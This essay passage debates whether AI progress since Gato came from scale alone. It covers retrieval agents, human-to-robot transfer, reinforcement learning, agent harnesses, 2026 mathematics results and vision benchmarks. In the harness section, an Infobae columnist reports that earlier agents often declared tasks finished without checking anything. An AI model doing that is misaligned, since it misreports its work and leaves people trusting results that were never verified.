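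On held-out tasks from Meta-World and Atari, this simple method did better than JAT, the open model based on Gato, even after the researchers had fine-tuned JAT on demonstrations of the same tasks. Giving JAT 5 to 10 times as much pretraining data did not close the gap.

Sridhar and colleagues then built REGENT, which combines the copied action with the output of a transformer pretrained on 145 environments. The transformer receives the 19 most similar moments from the demonstrations, along with the actions taken in them. In simplified form, REGENT's choice of action is

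$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \left(1-e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{network}}$$

where d is the distance between the current observation and its closest match, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.02, the copied action has a weight of 82%. At 0.3 its weight is only 5%, and the transformer makes nearly the whole decision.

REGENT consistently did better than copying alone, so its pretraining had helped in environments it had never encountered. Its ability to use examples carried over more than its skill at any particular game. When the researchers removed the copied action from the formula, REGENT did no better than random play in new environments. Retrieval also avoids the problem with Gato's prompts, because the context contains the most relevant moments of a demonstration instead of its opening fraction of a second.

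REGENT has about 139 million parameters and JAT about 193 million, so neither shows what a much larger network would do. The new environments also came from the same families as the training ones, and REGENT still struggled with unfamiliar simulated bodies and with long games such as Space Invaders. The study does provide a comparison that Gato's held-out tests lacked, with a method that simply looks up the nearest example. That method might already work well with 1,000 demonstrations of a task.

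### From human video to robots

Some of the best recent evidence on distant transfer comes from video of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the robot model π0.5 for four household tasks. In each task, an important element appeared only in recordings of people wearing cameras. For example, the robot data for one task showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed someone sorting them by colour. The researchers tracked the people's hands and treated the movements as data from another kind of robot.

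Three to five hours of human recordings per task raised the robot's success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53% to 63%. The robot put eggs in cartons more or less at random without the recordings and got 57% of them right, compared with 78% when it had them.

The benefit depended on how varied the model's pretraining was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions pretrained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. The human recordings did not help the versions with none or a quarter of that variety, but helped considerably at three quarters or more. Adding data from other kinds of robot to the pretraining increased the benefit further. In the egg task, broader pretraining made the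 robot better at learning to sort from people, but did not teach it to sort without the human recordings.

With little pretraining, the network's internal vectors for human and robot recordings formed separate groups, much like the clusters in Gato's map. As the pretraining became more varied, the groups also overlapped more, which suggests that the network was using the same internal features for both.

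All of these versions used the same model, so its size cannot explain the change. Distant transfer may therefore depend on enough varied data in between, as well as enough parameters. This fits the part of Kokotajlo's prediction about more tasks. But the versions trained on more of the variety also had more data, and nearly all of that data showed robots handling objects. The result supports training a robot on many more homes and tasks rather than on Atari.

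For the eggs and the dresser, human recordings worked nearly as well as similar amounts of data from the robot itself. For clearing the table, the robot's own data worked much better, and recordings from a different robot arm helped about as much as the human ones did.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a movement carry over from human video to robots. They kept the robot data fixed and pretrained models on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person human video. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements.

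Training on the full set of human video, rather than 1% of it, reduced the error in predicting where a real robot's wrists would move by 20.2% for the vision-language-action model and 18.8% for the world-action model. Part of this improvement may have come from less repetition. Human video supplied three quarters of the training samples in every run, so the models trained on 1% of it saw the same footage, about 18 hours, many times.

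After further training on simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. These are gains of only 13 and 14 successes in 240 attempts each, so either could be due to chance. But the changes in prediction error also suggested improvement, which makes a real but modest benefit more likely.

More human video did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger position. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands differ and because software that estimates hand movements from video makes errors. A person reaching for a cup can show a robot where to move its hand, but the robot may still need its own data to learn how to hold the cup.

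## Whether progress since 2022 came from scale alone

By late 2026, networks hundreds of times larger than Gato did far more than Gato could. De Freitas could cite them in support of his position, though his critics could reply that developers had added more than size. Both claims can be true because people used the word "scale" in three different ways.

### Three meanings of "scale"

In the narrowest sense, scaling means adding parameters and changing nothing else. Before Gato came out, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown the weakness of this approach with Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. De Freitas did not defend scaling in this sense, as Marcus acknowledged at the time.

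A wider sense of "scale" covers parameters, data and computation, as long as the training method stays the same. Sutskever, whom de Freitas had praised in his thread, described this sense in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that from about 2020, "scaling" meant scaling up one recipe, pretraining. Companies liked it, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. Research might produce nothing, but training a larger network with more data and computation would reliably produce a better model.

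By late 2022 the belief that scale would lead to general AI was known as "scaling maximalism", and Marcus listed three ways it could fail. There might not be enough data or enough computing power, or performance on some important tasks might not improve with scale. His example of such a task was understanding what people imply. If someone answers "I wore gloves" when asked whether they left fingerprints, they mean no. The best model at the time got 80.6% of such questions right, and for most models size made little difference.

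De Freitas's own list was broader still. It included learning from experience, so a new training method could count as scaling too.

| What "scale" covers | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | A larger network becomes generally capable with the same data and training | A smaller network wins by training on more data |
| Parameters, data and computation, with one training method | A much larger GPT-3, trained only to predict its data, matches the best systems of 2026 | Larger pretraining runs bring less, and new abilities come from other kinds of training |
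| De Freitas's full list | General AI comes from neural networks that learn from data and experience | General AI needs hand-built symbolic parts |

Outsiders cannot cleanly test whether scale alone drove progress, because laboratories usually change several things between models and publish little about their methods. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, February 2025) cites Grok 3, from Elon Musk's AI company, which used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 but still reported a nonexistent earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. These errors show that a model can remain unreliable after a large increase in scale, but not that the increase brought no benefit.

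The supply of text also limits scaling. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun says a typical large language model is trained on about 30 trillion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text. Training data could therefore grow about tenfold. If parameters grew in the same proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, training would need about 100 times the computation. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times the parameters would lower the loss on text by about 16%, but that figure is little help in predicting what new things the model could do. Sutskever considered the same hundredfold increase and thought it would make a difference but would not transform everything.

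### How developers built the systems of 2026

The leading models of 2026 still begin with pretraining on text and images, but developers now do much more afterwards.

The main addition is reinforcement learning. As Sutskever explained to Patel, developers give the network a problem and let it take thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that score to adjust every step that led to it. The network learns little for the computation this takes, because an attempt of 100,000 tokens yields a single score, while a pretraining document of the same length gives it 100,000 predictions to learn from. Sutskever believed companies were already using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was going by what people said on Twitter.

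Gato learned by imitating specialist agents that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Language models reverse this order by imitating human writing first and then training with reinforcement learning, which gives them a chance to do better than the people they imitated.

People who agree on these facts disagree about whether to call this scaling. De Freitas had put online learning on his list, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar view. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said in February that ingenuity and new methods matter less than computation, data and the length of training. Sutskever said he wouldn't even describe the work on reinforcement learning as scaling, because companies now had to ask whether they could find a more productive use for their computers. Developers did scale up reinforcement learning once they had adopted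 it, but a company that had only enlarged GPT-3 would never have started using it.

Developers also had models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which uses more computation at run time. In his February 2025 article, Marcus expected this to help for a while with some kinds of problems. He noted that companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and doubted it would work as well in the open-ended real world.

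Extra computation helps far more on problems where a machine can check the answer. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it will produce about ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. A laboratory with an automatic checker can almost always pick out a correct one, but without a checker someone has to search for the correct proofs among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

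The remaining additions are outside the network. A model working as an agent needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it information, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. The harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had more than 500,000 lines of code when Anthropic accidentally published it in March 2026. Infobae cites a university study that estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model specifies an action and the program carries it out.

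Marcus considers this a vindication. In a November 2026 interview he said that companies had been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023 and did not want to admit it. He calls this combination neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid approach he proposed in 2022. But the harness's share of the code is a poor measure of its importance, because the model's knowledge is in its parameters, not in those 500,000 lines. Infobae notes that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. It doesn't provide the symbols representing meaning that Marcus wanted in 2022.

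The harness does support his complaint that models were unreliable on their own. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would go wrong. Typical failures included declaring a task finished without checking anything and forgetting the middle of a long job.

### A different route from Gato's

DeepMind trained Gato from random parameters, mostly on control data. The systems that now come closest to general ability started as language models, and developers later trained them to act. They build most vision-language-action models for robots the same way.

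GEA, the pretrained agent from Apple and Georgia Tech, allows a rough comparison between the two routes, although it had about six times as many parameters as Gato. Szot and colleagues report success rates in Meta-World of 94.7% for GEA and 87.0% for Gato. In BabyAI the rates were 91.1% for GEA and 93.2% for Gato, but GEA had about a hundredth as many demonstrations and worked from images alone. In Atari, GEA reached 32.7% of expert level and Gato 31%. The experts, games and measures differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, pretraining seems to have greatly reduced the data needed in BabyAI without helping much in Atari.

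Online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by practicing, made a clearer difference. In a test with a 500-million-parameter version, it raised success at picking up objects in a simulated house from 57% to 83%. Szot and colleagues also trained the agent on recordings of its own attempts, once by having it imitate 10,000 successes and once by applying reinforcement learning to 10,000 attempts that included failures. Both methods made the agent worse, possibly because the recordings lacked variety. Such recordings can be useful, since DeepMind's RoboCat had improved by imitating its own attempts, but here the agent needed to keep acting and learning from the results.

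Reinforcement learning still depended on the earlier stages, though. Without first imitating demonstrations, the pretrained model could not match the imitation-trained agent through online practice. The result supports both de Freitas's decision to include online learning and Greene's view that an agent should obtain its own data. It counts against the idea that Gato needed only more parameters and more recordings.

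### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

AI systems can now solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes two further results from 26 October. OpenAI's model proved the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around in, for any number of dimensions, and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem.

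On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observed that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong.

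These results refute the common view that language models retrieve from a gigantic memory rather than invent new solutions. Xataka quotes LeCun as describing them this way. Researchers had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so OpenAI's model had no known disproof to retrieve.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in Lean over several years.

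OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers on 6 October suggests that models can do a lot with much less guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI did not explain the procedure. Marcus, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), complained that outsiders knew nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He thought the system could be a real step towards general AI, or merely combine Lean with artificial training data in a way that worked only for mathematics.

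The use of Lean also revives the argument about symbols. Marcus can say that the Riemann proof depended on a symbolic system built by people. De Freitas can reply that a network that writes 17.4 million lines of valid Lean has no trouble manipulating symbols. They disagree about whether symbols must be part of the mind or can be tools it uses. Here they were tools, which favours de Freitas, but the result could be trusted because of Lean's strict rules, which supports Marcus's complaint that networks alone are unreliable.

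Some mathematicians wanted an explanation as well as a correct answer. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. The article quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as objecting that this version does not explain why the hypothesis is true. A system can now settle a question before anyone understands the answer, which resembles the distinction between engineering and science in the 2022 conference debate.

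### Simple questions that models still get wrong

Four days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 much easier questions, some with pictures, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts.

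Small error rates lead to gaps of this kind. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. An agent that needs 20 such steps would complete them all 54% of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in conversation can therefore keep a company from leaving a long task to an agent.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning at run time helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had already misread the picture.

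The exam probably understates how well models answer everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Selecting questions this way can also exaggerate later improvement, which was Davis's objection to Alexander's test of GPT-3. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models have made significant progress on the exam in the past six months, a claim that calls for some caution for this reason.

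Other tests also show that vision is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Perception errors caused 53% of them, and abstract reasoning errors only 5%. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture did not show directly. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed 16% of the items in each of three runs, and 62% of the counting items. Models from different companies failed the same items, so the cause is probably not a flaw in one company's training.

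After the researchers added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 visual abilities in *HumanSightBench*. Although it was stronger overall than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max, it was worse at recognising colours.

In some kinds of visual judgment, however, models do at least as well as people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests the ability to work out how a movement changes a scene. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%. People often answered as though nothing had moved. Few people took part, and they did not answer the same set of questions as the models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

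Professional work combines vision with long tasks. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the company Artificial Analysis with 200 projects that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, the agent has to find inconsistencies between the floor plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements. This is a weighted average across projects, not the share of projects it completed without error. Such a system may save a specialist time, but the specialist still has to check its work.

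### What the disputants say now

In late 2025, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that researchers were finally accepting what he had been saying since 2022. If the slogan means that developers need only enlarge one pretraining recipe, the people building the models had largely abandoned it, and Sutskever said much the same. It is less clear that Marcus was right about what would follow. In February 2025 he had written that the leading companies were making mild improvements without solving the core problems. The mathematics of autumn 2026 was more than a mild improvement, although the models are still unreliable.

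Marcus has since focused more on how widely the new abilities apply. He compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which was impressive but did not lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates what has changed, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude models for programming and office work. Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that mathematics benefits from automatic checking in a way that medicine and business do not. He had predicted that difference, and the professional benchmark and research papers discussed below are consistent with it.

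Sutskever's main concern is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He told Patel about a model that fixes one programming error by introducing another, then restores the first when someone points out the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but will probably have a less successful career than one who practised for only 100 hours and did well. He also suspected that developers choose reinforcement-learning problems that resemble the benchmarks, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

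The contrast between the Riemann proof and the coffee mugs fits this description. Astra's success in controlling simulated robots, where GPT-5.5 had failed almost completely, is harder to interpret because the improvement could have come from better generalisation or from training on similar tasks, and the benchmark does not show which.

Sutskever proposes research as the remedy, with value functions as one example. A value function estimates during an attempt whether it is going well, as a chess player knows that losing a piece is bad before the game ends. This would let a network learn from a mistake without waiting for the final score. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks the same results would be possible without them, only more slowly. A new idea and more computation are therefore partly interchangeable for this improvement. He did not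 say the same about poor generalisation, which he considers the more fundamental problem.

LeCun acted on his view that important concepts are missing by leaving Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he regards large language models as a dead end. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has received more raw data through sight and touch than the largest language model has received from text. The models' errors in perception give his view some support, but it is hard to call the method a dead end while it is still producing such results in mathematics. His claim could still hold for robots that need to handle objects precisely, which Astra rarely managed.

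He has also become more critical of the goal itself. In 2022 he objected mainly to the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept and argues that AI should specialise. If that is right, the question of whether scale leads to general AI has no clear answer, and it would be more useful to ask which abilities improve with scale and how quickly.

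De Freitas's May 2022 list of remaining problems has held up better than his claim that the game was over. Developers went on to work on memory, modalities, new data and online learning, and the resulting systems are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Developers did not have to settle the philosophy of symbols first. But calling these items "scaling challenges" suggested that the remaining work was mostly carrying out a known plan, when researchers still had to find out how to do some of it. For example, the list named online learning but did not say how to make it work for a language model.

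In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study the effects of AI on society, offer a more specific way to measure what is left. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. To measure it, they give agents long, loosely defined projects, including AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models and better software around them. If both change at once, a higher score will show that agents have improved at research, but not how much the model contributed.
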